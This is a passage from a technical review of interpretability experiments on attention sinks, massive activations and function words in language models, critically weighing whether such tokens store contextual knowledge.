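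About two-thirds of the 13B model's 2.6-point gain came from one test set about causes and effects, where accuracy rose from 77% to 89%. The test sets mostly cover common sense and general science, and their prompts contain no passage with the answer. The results show that reducing attention to some delimiters can improve a model's answers, but they don't show that the model got better at taking facts from a text.

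A newer experiment did test retrieval, though it changed massive activations and not attention weights. Su and colleagues, in their study of hybrids, took six finished models with 340 million or 1.3 billion parameters and set four numbers to zero before each full-attention layer. These were the four largest coordinates of the first token. The average accuracies were:

| Test | Unchanged | Four numbers removed |
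|---|---|---|
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 70.1% | 66.8% |
| Simple science questions (ARC-Easy) | 65.6% | 56.4% |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 37.8% | 32.0% |
| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 45.4% | 15.3% |
| Finding a hidden fact, hardest of three versions | 36.9% | 4.3% |

The contrast looks larger than it is because random guessing scores 50% on PIQA and almost nothing on the hidden-fact test. Scores on most of the retrieval tests still fell far more than scores on the others. In the two models where the researchers removed four random coordinates instead, retrieval stayed close to normal.

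The deleted massive activations cannot have contained the facts, because they belonged to the first token, which has no access to the rest of the prompt in either kind of layer. The deletion must have disrupted how the model retrieves facts from other tokens, so the result does not show that massive activations hold contextual knowledge. Normalisation could have caused part of the damage by enlarging the remaining coordinates, but losses were still substantial when the researchers kept the normalisation factor at its original value.

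They also did the reverse and kept the massive activations high between full-attention layers. Average accuracy on four retrieval tests rose from 35.3% to 37.1%, even though the activations held nothing from the text. The common-sense scores barely changed.

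## Do sink tokens and function words store information about the context?

The causal mask prevents the first token of a text from storing anything about what follows. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) checked this in two models that take both images and text, and found that the start marker's vector was nearly the same for every input.

They then lifted the mask for the start marker in a single layer while the model read the prompt, so the marker could attend to everything after it and its vector depended on the prompt. When they compared this vector with the average vectors of 500 prompts, it matched the right one up to 97% of the time in Qwen3-VL 8B, against 0.2% by chance. With the same instruction to reason step by step in both cases, the average score of Llama 3.1 8B on four text-only tests rose from 56.2 to 60.9. On one of these tests, which asks for answers from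 a passage, the model still did better with the ordinary mask and no such instruction (51.6 against 48.7). Later tokens can evidently make some use of a summary at the sink's position, but the mask in an ordinary model prevents one from forming there.

In the first layer, a similar limit applies to every token. Each token's key and value come from its own starting vector, before attention has mixed in information from other tokens. A first-layer head that attends to "the" therefore cannot retrieve a summary of the other words from it.

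From the second layer on, any token except the first can hold information about the text before it. This includes later sinks and function words (words such as "the" and "of" that have a grammatical role but little meaning). Such a token could store a summary of earlier text, mark the tokens that attend to it as belonging to the same segment, or add the same constant to the output regardless of the text. Only a summary is contextual knowledge. Researchers can test for these roles by replacing the token's vector with its vector from a different text. This should change the model's answer if the vector holds a summary, but not if it is a constant.

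### Words that draw attention

Some tokens in the middle of a text attract a lot of attention, possibly because they store summaries of the context. In *Exploring Attention Attractors in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 2 7B on 232 texts of 4,096 tokens and called a token an attention attractor if it received at least 0.03% of all the attention. In the early layers, the attractors were mostly words such as "the", full stops and line breaks. In the middle layers, the most common one was the apostrophe. Attractors also spread their own attention more evenly over distant text than other tokens did, as one would expect if they collect summaries.

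To trace where information flows, Wang and colleagues used a measure called saliency. For tokens *i* and *j* in layer *l*, it is

$$I_l(i,j) = \left|\, \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{h,l}(i,j)\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha_{h,l}(i,j)} \right|$$

Here α is the attention weight that *i* gives to *j* in head *h*, *H* is the number of heads, and *L* is the model's prediction error on the last 128 tokens. The derivative measures how much the error changes when the weight changes slightly. If a weight is 0.2 and its derivative is −0.5, the product is −0.1, so removing that attention would raise the error by roughly 0.1. The formula averages over heads before taking the absolute value, so heads with opposite effects cancel out.

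Saliency was higher from earlier text to attractors than between other tokens, and higher from attractors to the tokens being predicted than from other tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that attractors gather information from the context and pass it to the prediction.

Part of this result follows from how the tokens were chosen. Attention weight is a factor in saliency, so tokens selected for receiving a lot of attention will tend to have high saliency towards the prediction. Token position alone could produce the other part. Suppose every token divided its attention equally among itself and all earlier tokens. The first 29% of the tokens in a 4,096-token text would then count as attractors, simply because so many tokens come after them. Early tokens also have fewer tokens to attend to, so they give each one more weight. The average weight from an attractor to an earlier token would be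 more than four times the average from the other tokens, even though no token would be gathering any special information.

Position can't explain why the attractors in the middle layers are so often apostrophes, but it could explain much of the difference in the early layers, where attractors are most common. Saliency also only estimates the effect of removing a connection, so the claim needs tests that remove something and measure the effect.

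### Rebuilding a text from one token

A more direct way to look for a summary is to try to read it out. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, took one token's vectors from all layers, combined them into a single vector, and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the preceding text from it. The score for token *i* is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

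where *e* is the combined vector and the *w* are the preceding tokens. A low score means that the copy found the true text likely. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, determiners (such as "the" and "this") and punctuation had the lowest scores, and nouns had among the highest. The pattern held across models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

This is good evidence that the vectors of function words contain information about earlier text. It does not show that the model uses this information, because the copy was separately trained to extract it. A noun's vector must also represent the noun itself, which may leave less room for context or make the context harder to extract.

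Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore deleted such tokens from the input. Their main test of context was BABILong, which scatters simple facts through up to 4,000 tokens of text from books and asks a question about them. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Deleted from the input | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.0 | 37.3 | 38.8 | 36.6 |
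| Articles ("a", "an", "the") | 38.6 | 36.8 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| Punctuation | 37.7 | 32.2 | 35.9 | 33.3 |
| Common function words | 33.4 | 32.4 | 33.1 | 32.6 |
| Function words and punctuation | 32.2 | 31.4 | 30.7 | 32.2 |
| Only what GPT-4o judged safe to delete | 38.7 | 31.2 | 36.0 | 30.8 |

Deleting punctuation lowered accuracy in every model, but it also removes the boundaries between facts and produces text unlike almost anything in the training data, so accuracy might fall even if a model stored no context in its punctuation. Deleting function words can also change what a sentence means. To avoid this, GPT-4o was told to delete a token only if the meaning stayed the same, and the last row shows the results. But in Mistral and Qwen, its selective deletions did slightly more harm than deleting every function word and punctuation mark. If the harm came from losing stored context, deleting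 fewer of the tokens that store it should do less harm.

The results for articles also fit poorly with the idea that function words store context. Determiners were among the best tokens for reconstructing the text, yet two of the four models did about as well without articles. Razzhigaev and colleagues found similar losses on MMLU, the set of exam questions, where Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation. Those questions come without a passage, so this result provides little evidence about memory for a long context.

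### Keeping only the frequent words

Wang and colleagues ran a better test, in which the model first read the normal text. They then deleted most of the content words from the KV cache, keeping only the first four tokens and any token among the 256 most frequent in a large collection of web text. This removed about half of the cache. The remaining tokens had already attended to the deleted ones, so any summary they had formed was still in the cache.

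| Test | Llama 3 8B, full cache | Frequent words only | Qwen2 7B, full cache | Frequent words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 90.3 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 85.0 |
| Questions that need several documents (HotpotQA) | 44.9 | 23.2 | 13.3 | 12.0 |
| Questions about research papers (Qasper) | 31.8 | 8.2 | 43.6 | 19.2 |
| Classifying questions from examples (TREC) | 73.5 | 5.0 | 77.0 | 5.5 |
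| Matching a summary to a paragraph | 71.0 | 27.9 | 76.0 | 54.5 |
| Summarising meetings (QMSum) | 23.0 | 21.3 | 23.4 | 20.8 |

This reduced Llama 3 8B's score by about half on HotpotQA and three quarters on Qasper, which both test answering questions from documents, so the frequent words cannot have held most of the facts the model needed. Wang and colleagues say that performance is largely preserved on most tasks, but that is too generous for this kind of question answering.

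TriviaQA looks like an exception, probably because its questions concern widely known facts and a model could answer many of them from parametric knowledge, without any passage. The order of the losses fits this explanation. Llama 3 8B kept 99% of its score on TriviaQA, 52% on HotpotQA, which uses facts from Wikipedia, and 26% on Qasper, where the answers are details of individual papers that a model is unlikely to have memorised. However, another pruning method, which removed as many tokens but chose them by the length of their vectors, lowered the TriviaQA score to 79.9, so the cache must matter somewhat. The frequent words may better preserve the layout of the worked examples in the prompt. A run without any passage would show how much the model already knew, but Wang and colleagues did not report one.

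The paragraph test is the best evidence in the table that frequent words store information about the context. The model is given 30 paragraphs and a summary, and must give the number of the paragraph that the summary describes. Guessing would score about 3%, and the model cannot have learned the order of the paragraphs in training. With only frequent words in the cache, Qwen2 7B still scored 54.5%. The same model lost more than half of its score on Qasper, so the frequent words may store enough information to identify what a paragraph is about but not to recover its details.

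Even this result is weakened by the fact that the frequent tokens include pieces of longer words. In a sample of pruned text from Wang and colleagues, "flicked and probed" becomes "ed anded". Some of the stored information may therefore be in the endings of content words rather than in function words. The researchers also did not compare the frequent tokens with the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

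The loss on TREC occurred because the pruning deleted the category names shown with the questions in the prompt. In some layers of Llama 3 8B, more than 40% of these names were attention attractors. So attractors can be words whose own meaning the model needs, and we cannot tell from a high attention weight whether a token holds a summary or is simply relevant.

### Hiding and swapping tokens in an intact text

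Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, also left the text intact, but hid tokens instead of deleting them. They gave each model four worked examples of a classification task, such as sorting news articles by topic, followed by a new case. The tokens of the new case could attend to the examples only in part. The correct labels of the examples always remained visible. These are the average accuracies on six tasks:

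| Hidden from the new case | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.7% | 80.2% | 81.6% |
| Content words | 66.9% | 79.6% | 80.1% |
| Function words and punctuation | 68.2% | 79.4% | 77.3% |
| Template words ("Article:", "Answer:") | 37.9% | 57.4% | 48.9% |

Hiding the content words made little difference. To test whether this was because the model didn't need the examples' content for these tasks, Bai and colleagues deleted the content words from the prompt, so that no other token could take in information from them. In Llama 7B, accuracy was 72.8% with the content words hidden and 54.9% with them deleted. Deletion gave lower accuracy than hiding in all four models they compared, by 5 to 18 points. The remaining tokens had therefore probably taken in something useful from the content words, although the deletion also made the examples read strangely, which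 may have lowered accuracy too.

Those remaining tokens include the labels and the template words, so the gap doesn't show that function words stored the information. That information was also simple, because the model could see the whole new case and needed the examples only to tell what kind of task it was.

The large losses without template words look more like a failure of format than a loss of stored knowledge. On the four-topic news task, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 85.0% to 0.9%. Random guessing among the topics would score about 25%, so the model must have stopped answering with one of them. Without access to "Answer:" in the examples, it apparently lacked the cue that a label should come next.

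Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, applied the swap test to full stops. They fine-tuned three small models to answer logic questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then replaced the first full stop's vector, one layer at a time, with the vector from another prompt, and asked about the sentence in that other prompt. In a DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters, the answers matched the other prompt about 20% of the time for swaps at most layers, but about 60% of the time at layer 4. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but the swap had almost no effect in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model.

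In DeepSeek, the token must store something about its sentence, because swapping a value that was the same in both prompts would have no effect. But the storage is brief, since the effect disappears after layer 4, and Gemma learned the same task with 96% accuracy without it.

Chauhan and colleagues also set the vectors of full stops and question marks to zero, or kept only those vectors and set all the others to zero. In five of GPT-2's 12 layers, the model needed these tokens and could answer from them alone. The same was true of one layer in DeepSeek and none in Gemma. The results for GPT-2's last layers are weak evidence about punctuation itself, because the question mark comes at the end of the prompt, where a left-to-right model usually produces its answer. Everything relevant has to reach that position eventually, whatever token is there.

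### Marking a segment

A later sink can help a model use its context without storing any of it. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". A sink draws attention from the tokens after it (catch), its value vector adds the same component to each of them (tag), and a later layer uses that component to recognise them as a group (release).

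They show how this works with a model that uses two attention layers to average the numbers after a separator. For the sequence 3, 1, separator, 0, 2, the right answer is (0 + 2)/2 = 1. Every token has two coordinates, one for its number and one for its tag. The tag starts at −1 for number tokens and at a large negative value, here −20, for the separator.

In the first layer, the score between two tokens is the dot product of their vectors. The last token's score is 2 × 0 + (−1) × (−20) = 20 with the separator and at most 7 with any number, so it gives the separator almost all its attention. The value matrix discards the number and reverses the sign of the tag, so the last token receives (0, 20) and its vector changes from (2, −1) to (2, 19). The tokens before the separator cannot attend to it and receive only (0, 1) from each other.

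| Token | Vector at the start | Vector after the first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| Separator | (0, −20) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 19) |
| 2 | (2, −1) | (2, 19) |

In the second layer, the last token compares tags. Its score is 19 × 19 = 361 with each of the two tagged tokens and 0 with all the others, so it attends equally to those two. The value matrix now passes on only the numbers, and the output is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

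The separator's tag is 20 whatever the numbers are, so the sink holds no contextual knowledge in this example. The numbers stay in their own tokens, and the sink only lets the model find the right ones. Zhang and colleagues say such a task requires this mechanism, but their theorem shows only that one setting of the weights solves it.

The evidence from a real model is mostly visual. In an early layer of Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, one head had two sinks, and its outputs fell into two groups according to which sink a token attended to. The groups were still visible in layer 17. This fits the proposal, but tokens from different parts of a text could also form groups because the parts differ in content. A stricter test would give one group the other sink's tag and check whether later layers processed it as part of the other segment.

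Zhang and colleagues also compressed the model in several ways and found that it benefited more from worked examples in the prompt when compressed with a method that preserved its sinks. The methods differ in many other ways, so the sinks may not be the reason.

Tags can separate two segments only if the two sinks have different value vectors. But normalisation makes sink tokens with massive activations almost identical, so their tags would be nearly the same. Tagging is therefore more plausible for sinks without massive activations, or in layers before massive activations form. Zhang and colleagues exclude the first token from this mechanism and accept that its sink acts as a constant.

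### Constants in models that see and hear

Models that take images are an apparent exception to the idea that sinks are constants. Many consist of an image encoder, which turns patches of the picture into tokens, and a language model, which reads these tokens along with the text. The encoder has no causal mask, so any of its tokens can gather information from the whole picture. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) finds that the encoder's sinks hold coarse, high-level information about the image and affect the model's answers.

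The language model also forms sinks on image tokens, but usually different ones. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model gives little attention to the encoder's sinks. The image tokens that become sinks inside the language model have a similarity of more than 0.95 from one image to another, even before its first layer. In models built on Llama 2 7B, researchers recognise these sinks by large values at coordinates 1415 and 2533, where sinks in text also have their massive activations. A vector that is almost the same for every picture can hardly describe any of them. (An encoder sink can still affect the answer despite its low weight if its value vector is long.)

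In examples from *SAGE* (2026), the early and final layers attended to almost the same image regions for three different prompts, while the regions that the middle layers attended to changed with the prompt.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, studied models that process video, sound and text together. They describe the sink's value vector as a "global signal". By their reasoning, it is global because it reaches every token, rather than because it contains information from every token. They split a head's output into a part from the sinks and a part from all other tokens. If most tokens attend to the sink with similar weight, the sinks' part is nearly the same for all of them. The main sink in these models is typically the first token, which comes before the video and so contains no information from it.

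Several experiments by Yoo and colleagues show that the sink matters. When they set the largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, attention to the sink collapsed, and accuracy on questions about videos with sound fell from 54.1% to 48.6% in one model and from 51.7% to 37.8% in another. They interpret this as evidence that the key carries meaningful information. But accuracy would also fall if the key were the same in every context, because the model learned to rely on the sink and the edit removed it.

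They also removed individual heads that gave most of their attention to sinks. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.76 raised overall accuracy on one test by 1.4 points, while removing a head with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.9 points. So a head that attends mostly to sinks can still matter to the model's accuracy. But the second head gave about a fifth of its attention to other tokens, and the model may have needed that part.

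Another experiment by Yoo and colleagues tests the constant directly. Like Zhu and colleagues, they lifted the causal mask for sink tokens so that these tokens could attend to the rest of the context, starting from the layer where the sink first appeared. The head outputs at the sink stayed almost identical, and accuracy rose by only 0.1 to 0.3 points. This would be expected if massive activations had already formed, because normalisation would then have shrunk any new information in the vector to almost nothing.

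Zhu and colleagues may have had more success because they chose the best layer for each model and test. In Qwen3-VL 8B, their change also reduced the attention to the start marker by 52 percentage points. We would expect this drop if the mixing had stopped massive activations from forming, as it does in ordinary later tokens. If so, a token cannot easily be a strong sink and hold a detailed summary at the same time.

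### A count of attention in Mistral 7B

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) shows how much attention is left for reading summaries. It sorted all the attention in Mistral 7B's 1,024 heads by where it went, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. Sinks received 60% of the total. About half of the remaining 40% went to tokens no more than 64 places back. Content words further back received 18.4% of that 40% and function words further back 17.3%, so each group got about 7% of all attention.

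Oskin then tested whether these distant tokens help to predict the next word. For each group of tokens, Oskin took the 16 heads that attended to it most and predicted that the text would continue as it had at the place they attended to. With the heads for distant content words, this rule improved agreement with the model's own predictions by about 1.6 percentage points over a simple forecast from the words alone. With the heads for distant function words, the improvement was at most 0.14 points. Oskin concludes that attention to distant function words works like attention to a sink and carries no information that the model uses.

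The test is too narrow for that conclusion because it detects copying, and a summary in the value vector of "the" would not show up as a copied word. A better reason to doubt that these heads read summaries is that the ones that attend most to distant function words are in the first layer, where no token has taken in any context yet.

The count is also weak evidence about line breaks. Oskin counted every line break as a sink, along with the first 64 tokens and any token that received more than 5% of a passage's attention. But only the first line break had the extremely long vector typical of a sink, about 700 times the median length in an early layer. Later line breaks had vectors of ordinary length, so they could well store information about the text, and some of the 60% may be attention to tokens that do.

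Another experiment in the same paper measures more directly how much stored context matters. Oskin replaced the value vectors of distant tokens with those from earlier occurrences of the same tokens, which keeps each word's identity but discards the information it had stored about its surroundings. This reduced prediction accuracy only about a sixth as much as deleting the values did. Mistral 7B therefore seems to get mostly the word itself from a distant token, not a summary of the text around it. The replacement tests used a single document and did not separate function words from content words. Context may make up a larger share of what function words contribute, because they have less meaning of their own.

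## What happens when massive values in queries and keys are overwritten?

The experiments on full stops and function words changed or hid particular tokens. Massive values belong to coordinates of a head's queries or keys, so studying them requires a different kind of ablation. Jin and colleagues overwrote the largest of these coordinates while three models read their prompts. The models then failed at nearly every task that depends on the prompt, but still answered most yes-or-no questions about well-known facts. The researchers conclude that massive values are critical for contextual knowledge and matter much less for parametric knowledge.

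Queries and keys determine only where a head attends, so a massive value in either can at most help the head attend to the tokens that hold the passkey. It cannot carry the passkey into the residual stream.

### Replacing one number per head and token

For every token *i* and head *h*, Jin and colleagues replaced the largest coordinate with an average:

$$X_{i,h,k^*} \leftarrow \text{mean}(X), \qquad k^* = \arg\max_{k} X_{i,h,k}$$

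Here *X* contains all the queries, and the researchers treated the keys the same way. In Llama 3 8B, this changes one of the 128 numbers in each query and each key. They made the change only during prefill, because also making it during decoding would have damaged the model's general ability to write. But the model computes the first token of its answer at the end of prefill, and all later tokens attend to the stored keys of the prompt, which presumably still contain the replaced numbers. So the change probably affects decoding too.

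The experiment's formula doesn't overwrite exactly the massive values, which are defined as coordinates whose size over the whole sequence is more than five times the head's average. The formula selects a coordinate separately for each token, and it always replaces exactly one, even if the head has no massive values or several. Taken literally, it also selects the largest positive number, whereas the definition squares the numbers and so ignores their sign. In a query with the coordinates 0.5, −14, 9 and 1, the formula would replace the 9 and leave the −14. The two rules probably agree in many heads, since massive values tend to be large at most tokens.

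These are the accuracies in percent before and after the change:

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Algebra with five options (AQUA-RAT) | 63.8 → 16.5 | 53.5 → 9.7 | 56.7 → 19.7 |
| 6-digit passkey, up to 128 tokens | 100 → 2 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 9 |
| 12-digit passkey, up to 256 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 1 |
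| 48-digit passkey, up to 1,024 tokens | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0 |
| Is a film review positive? (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Is a city in a given country? (Cities) | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Facts about art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |
| Facts about technology | 81.0 → 72.0 | 92.5 → 74.9 | 90.0 → 71.0 |
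| Facts about celebrities | 92.5 → 82.0 | 95.0 → 73.0 | 93.5 → 71.0 |

As a control, they overwrote small coordinates instead. No score then fell by more than 1.2 points.

The passkey results are the best evidence for the conclusion, because the answer is short and appears only in the prompt, and the intact models never missed it. The word problems are less suitable because they came from GSM8K's public training set, so the models may have seen some of them during training. They also need long answers, which leave more room for error. If every generated token had a 2% chance of ruining the answer, a one-token answer would fail 2% of the time and a 150-token solution 95% of the time, even if the model had read both questions equally well.

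### How much factual knowledge survives

On their project page, Jin and colleagues put the loss on the factual tasks at only 15–20%. All five of these tasks ask for "yes" or "no", or "true" or "false", so a model that guessed would still score about 50%. A fairer measure is the share of its margin over guessing that a model loses:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - 50}$$

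For Llama 3 8B on Cities, this is (99.4 − 88.2)/(99.4 − 50), or 23%. The other losses are all larger:

| Task | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 47% | 23% | 34% |
| Sports | 43% | 46% | 47% |
| Art | 47% | 68% | 58% |
| Technology | 29% | 41% | 48% |
| Celebrities | 25% | 49% | 52% |

On average, the models lost between 38% and 48% of their margin. In a small 2026 replication on Llama 2 7B, Cities fell from 89.5% to 57.5%, which is about four-fifths of the margin. Passkey retrieval, where guessing scores almost nothing, lost between 91% and 100%, so the contextual tasks still suffered more. But the contrast is one of degree, and much smaller than the raw scores suggest. (The correction assumes that the models always gave one of the two permitted answers. If some replies were unusable, the models may have kept more of their knowledge than the table implies.)

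The factual tasks also require the model to read its prompt. A typical Cities item asks whether the statement "The city of Lodz is in the Dominican Republic" is true. The statements come from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which constructed them so that those ending in, for example, "China" were not disproportionately true, so the country's name alone is little help. To reach 88%, Llama 3 8B had to take both names from the prompt, combine them at the position where it answers, and compare them with what it had learned in training. Its attention heads must still have been moving much information between nearby tokens.

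### Replies that are not answers

Film reviews are either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would be right about half the time. After overwriting, the models scored 1.8%, 11.0% and 6.5%. It is much more likely that they rarely gave a verdict than that they got nearly every review backwards. If about half of the verdicts they did give were right, as with guessing, then only about 22% of Llama 3 8B's replies and under 4% of Gemma's contained a verdict.

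Jin and colleagues report a similar result in their appendix. The model reads that A > B and B > C, then chooses one of three statements about A and C, so guessing would score 33%. If the printed figures are proportions, overwriting the massive values lowered the score from 77% to 3% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 59% to 12% for Mistral 7B. For passkeys, they say a model may not even be able to respond in the 128-token version once the massive values are gone.

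The appendix also prints several replies to the film reviews. Gemma responded as if the user wanted to make a film and offered to help brainstorm. Qwen offered to continue a story in which the main character, Lena, discusses Ingmar Bergman at a film festival, perhaps in Stockholm. One of the reviews in the appendix is about a Swedish film whose main character is a drama student called Lena, and it mentions both Stockholm and Bergman. It seems almost certain that this review was in Qwen's prompt. If so, Qwen took in facts from the review but ignored the request to judge it, which is still a failure to use the context because the request is part of the prompt too.

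Llama's replies are stranger, and some contain text that seems to come from the prompt. One complains at length about factual mistakes in a film about the actress Lucille Ball. Its sentences appear word for word in a real IMDB review, which is visible in a preview of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Another reply begins in the middle of a word and ends with the instruction to judge the statement negative or positive. Either the model copied its prompt, or the software recorded part of the prompt as the model's output. If the model copied it, the model could still reproduce long stretches of its context exactly, which is hard to reconcile with its failure to retrieve a six-digit number. If the software was at fault, some of the accuracy scores may also be wrong.

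Perplexity rose sharply, which also suggests general damage:

| Model and task | Unchanged | Small coordinates overwritten | Largest coordinates overwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, film reviews | 8.4 | 8.9 | 112.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, word problems | 4.2 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, film reviews | 14.4 | 12.7 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, word problems | 6.1 | 6.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, film reviews | 8.5 | 8.6 | 14.7 |
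| Qwen2.5 7B, word problems | 2.0 | 2.2 | 8.6 |

Jin and colleagues take this as further support for their conclusion. But they give perplexities only for tasks they classify as contextual, so we can't tell from them whether the models wrote any better when a question called for parametric knowledge. Perplexity can also understate the damage. One altered model repeated a phrase about divisibility endlessly, and this text had a perplexity of only 2.99.

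They also measured how repetitive the replies were by calculating the share of two-word sequences that were unique. For Gemma's replies to film reviews, this share fell from 81% to 8.5%, so the model must have given nearly the same reply to many reviews.

Cities and the film reviews both call for one of two answers, but the altered models answered most of the Cities items and hardly any of the reviews. One difference is that a Cities item is a single sentence, while a review can run to several hundred words. All five factual tasks pair a one-sentence question with a one-word answer, and none of the contextual tasks in the main comparison does. The inequality problems come closest, but their scores are so far below chance that they probably reflect the format of the replies more than reasoning.

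Adding two kinds of question would separate the effect of the knowledge's source from the effect of the task's form. One is a contextual question as short as a Cities item, such as a sentence that places an invented town in Peru, followed by "Is it in Peru?" The other is a factual question that needs more than a yes or no answer, such as one asking for a country's capital.

### What overwriting does to attention

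The results hardly depend on the replacement number. In Llama 3 8B, accuracy on word problems fell to 4.0% with the mean, 1.6% with zero and 2.7% with the minimum. In Gemma, Jin and colleagues also tried the maximum, and all four scores were between 14.3% and 15.2%. It may seem odd that making a large number even larger would do the same damage as setting it to zero, but softmax offers a likely explanation. Suppose that a head's massive value is at the same coordinate for every token. If all the keys then have the same number there, this coordinate adds the same amount *c* to each of a query's scores, and the amount cancels:

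$$\frac{e^{s_j + c}}{\sum_n e^{s_n + c}} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_n e^{s_n}}$$

Overwriting a coordinate with any constant therefore removes the differences between tokens there. If a head uses those differences to tell a passkey from filler, it can no longer find the passkey.

The head might also use the massive values to keep its attention on the sink. Suppose ordinary keys have 12 at the massive coordinate, ordinary queries have −12, and the first token's much shorter key has 0. With 128 coordinates per head, the massive coordinate adds −144/√128 ≈ −12.7 to the score of every ordinary token and nothing to the first token's score. All else being equal, the first token then gets more than 300,000 times the weight of any other single token. Overwriting that coordinate with the same number in every key would remove this advantage.

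It isn't clear how many heads work like this, and Jin and colleagues did not report attention weights before and after the change. But the possibility matters because Llama 3.1 8B did about as badly on word problems when Rulli and colleagues blocked its sink. A first-token sink contains no information from the rest of the prompt, so performance can fall this much without the model losing any stored contextual knowledge.

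The experiment changed the queries and keys of all tokens in the prompt, including the passkey, the filler and the question, so it does not show that massive values highlight any particular token or passage. One could test that by overwriting the coordinate only in the keys of the passkey's tokens and, in a separate run, only in the keys of an equal number of filler tokens. If massive values mark relevant text, the first change should do far more harm than the second.

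### Small coordinates are a weak control

Jin and colleagues replaced between 1 and 20 of the smallest coordinates in each query and key, and task scores stayed about the same throughout. If "smallest" means closest to zero, this result was inevitable, because such coordinates add almost nothing to an attention score. Suppose the 128 coordinates of a head's query or key followed a bell curve centred on zero, with no massive values. The 20 closest to zero would account for only about 0.2% of the vector's squared length. Replacing them with an average that is probably also near zero leaves nearly every attention weight almost unchanged.

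The printed formula has no absolute value, so "smallest" could mean most negative rather than closest to zero. The control would then be much stronger, because it would overwrite some large negative numbers without harming the model. The researchers describe the coordinates only as minimum values, which could mean either.

In either case, the control shows only that some changes are harmless. To test whether massive values have a special role in contextual knowledge, one could compare overwriting them with a change that disturbs attention just as much, such as adding enough noise to other coordinates to raise perplexity by the same amount. The claim would be much more convincing if the noise reduced accuracy equally on factual questions and passkey retrieval, while overwriting massive values mainly reduced accuracy on passkey retrieval.

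Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, used better controls in a related experiment. The models had to find a random five-character passphrase hidden in text from old books. Bayram first looked for retrieval heads, which attend to the part of the context with the requested information. A head qualified if, at the position where the model answers, its largest attention weight fell on the passphrase in more than a tenth of the test prompts. Between 4% and 9% of the heads in four models qualified. Switching off all 87 retrieval heads in one model reduced recall from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect.

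Bayram then set 32 of the 128 coordinates in the retrieval heads to zero:

| Coordinates set to zero | Recall |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 32 random coordinates | 98% |
| The 32 that RoPE rotates most slowly | 18% |

The same change to slow coordinates had no effect in other heads from the same layers. This shows that the damage depends on what the head does, and that zeroing 32 coordinates does not by itself break the model.

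Bayram chose coordinates by rotation speed rather than size, so this is only an indirect test of massive values, which tend to be among the slow coordinates. The result still makes it more plausible that some query and key coordinates are especially important for finding facts in a prompt. It also suggests refining the earlier experiment by overwriting massive values only in retrieval heads, and then only in the other heads. Overwriting them in all heads at once mixes any effect on retrieval with the effects of changing the other 91% to 96% of heads.

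### When the prompt contradicts the facts

If overwriting massive values removes contextual knowledge, it should protect a model from false statements in its prompt. Jin and colleagues tested this with altered Cities questions. They told the models that geographical knowledge had changed and New York was now in the United Kingdom, then asked whether New York was still a city in the United States. The intact Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B scored about 50%, and both scored clearly higher when their massive values were overwritten. The researchers infer that the false claim misled the intact models into guessing, while the altered models ignored it and relied on parametric knowledge.

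The scoring makes this hard to interpret. A reply apparently counts as correct if it agrees with the real world, so a model that believes its prompt gets marked down for it. What any strategy would score depends on how many of the original statements are true. The table assumes that the false claim always moves the city to a third country, as in the New York example:

| Strategy | Half of the original statements true | All of them true |
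|---|---|---|
| Believe the prompt | 50% | 0% |
| Ignore the claim and use parametric knowledge | near 100% | near 100% |
| Guess | 50% | 50% |
| Always answer "yes" | 50% | 100% |

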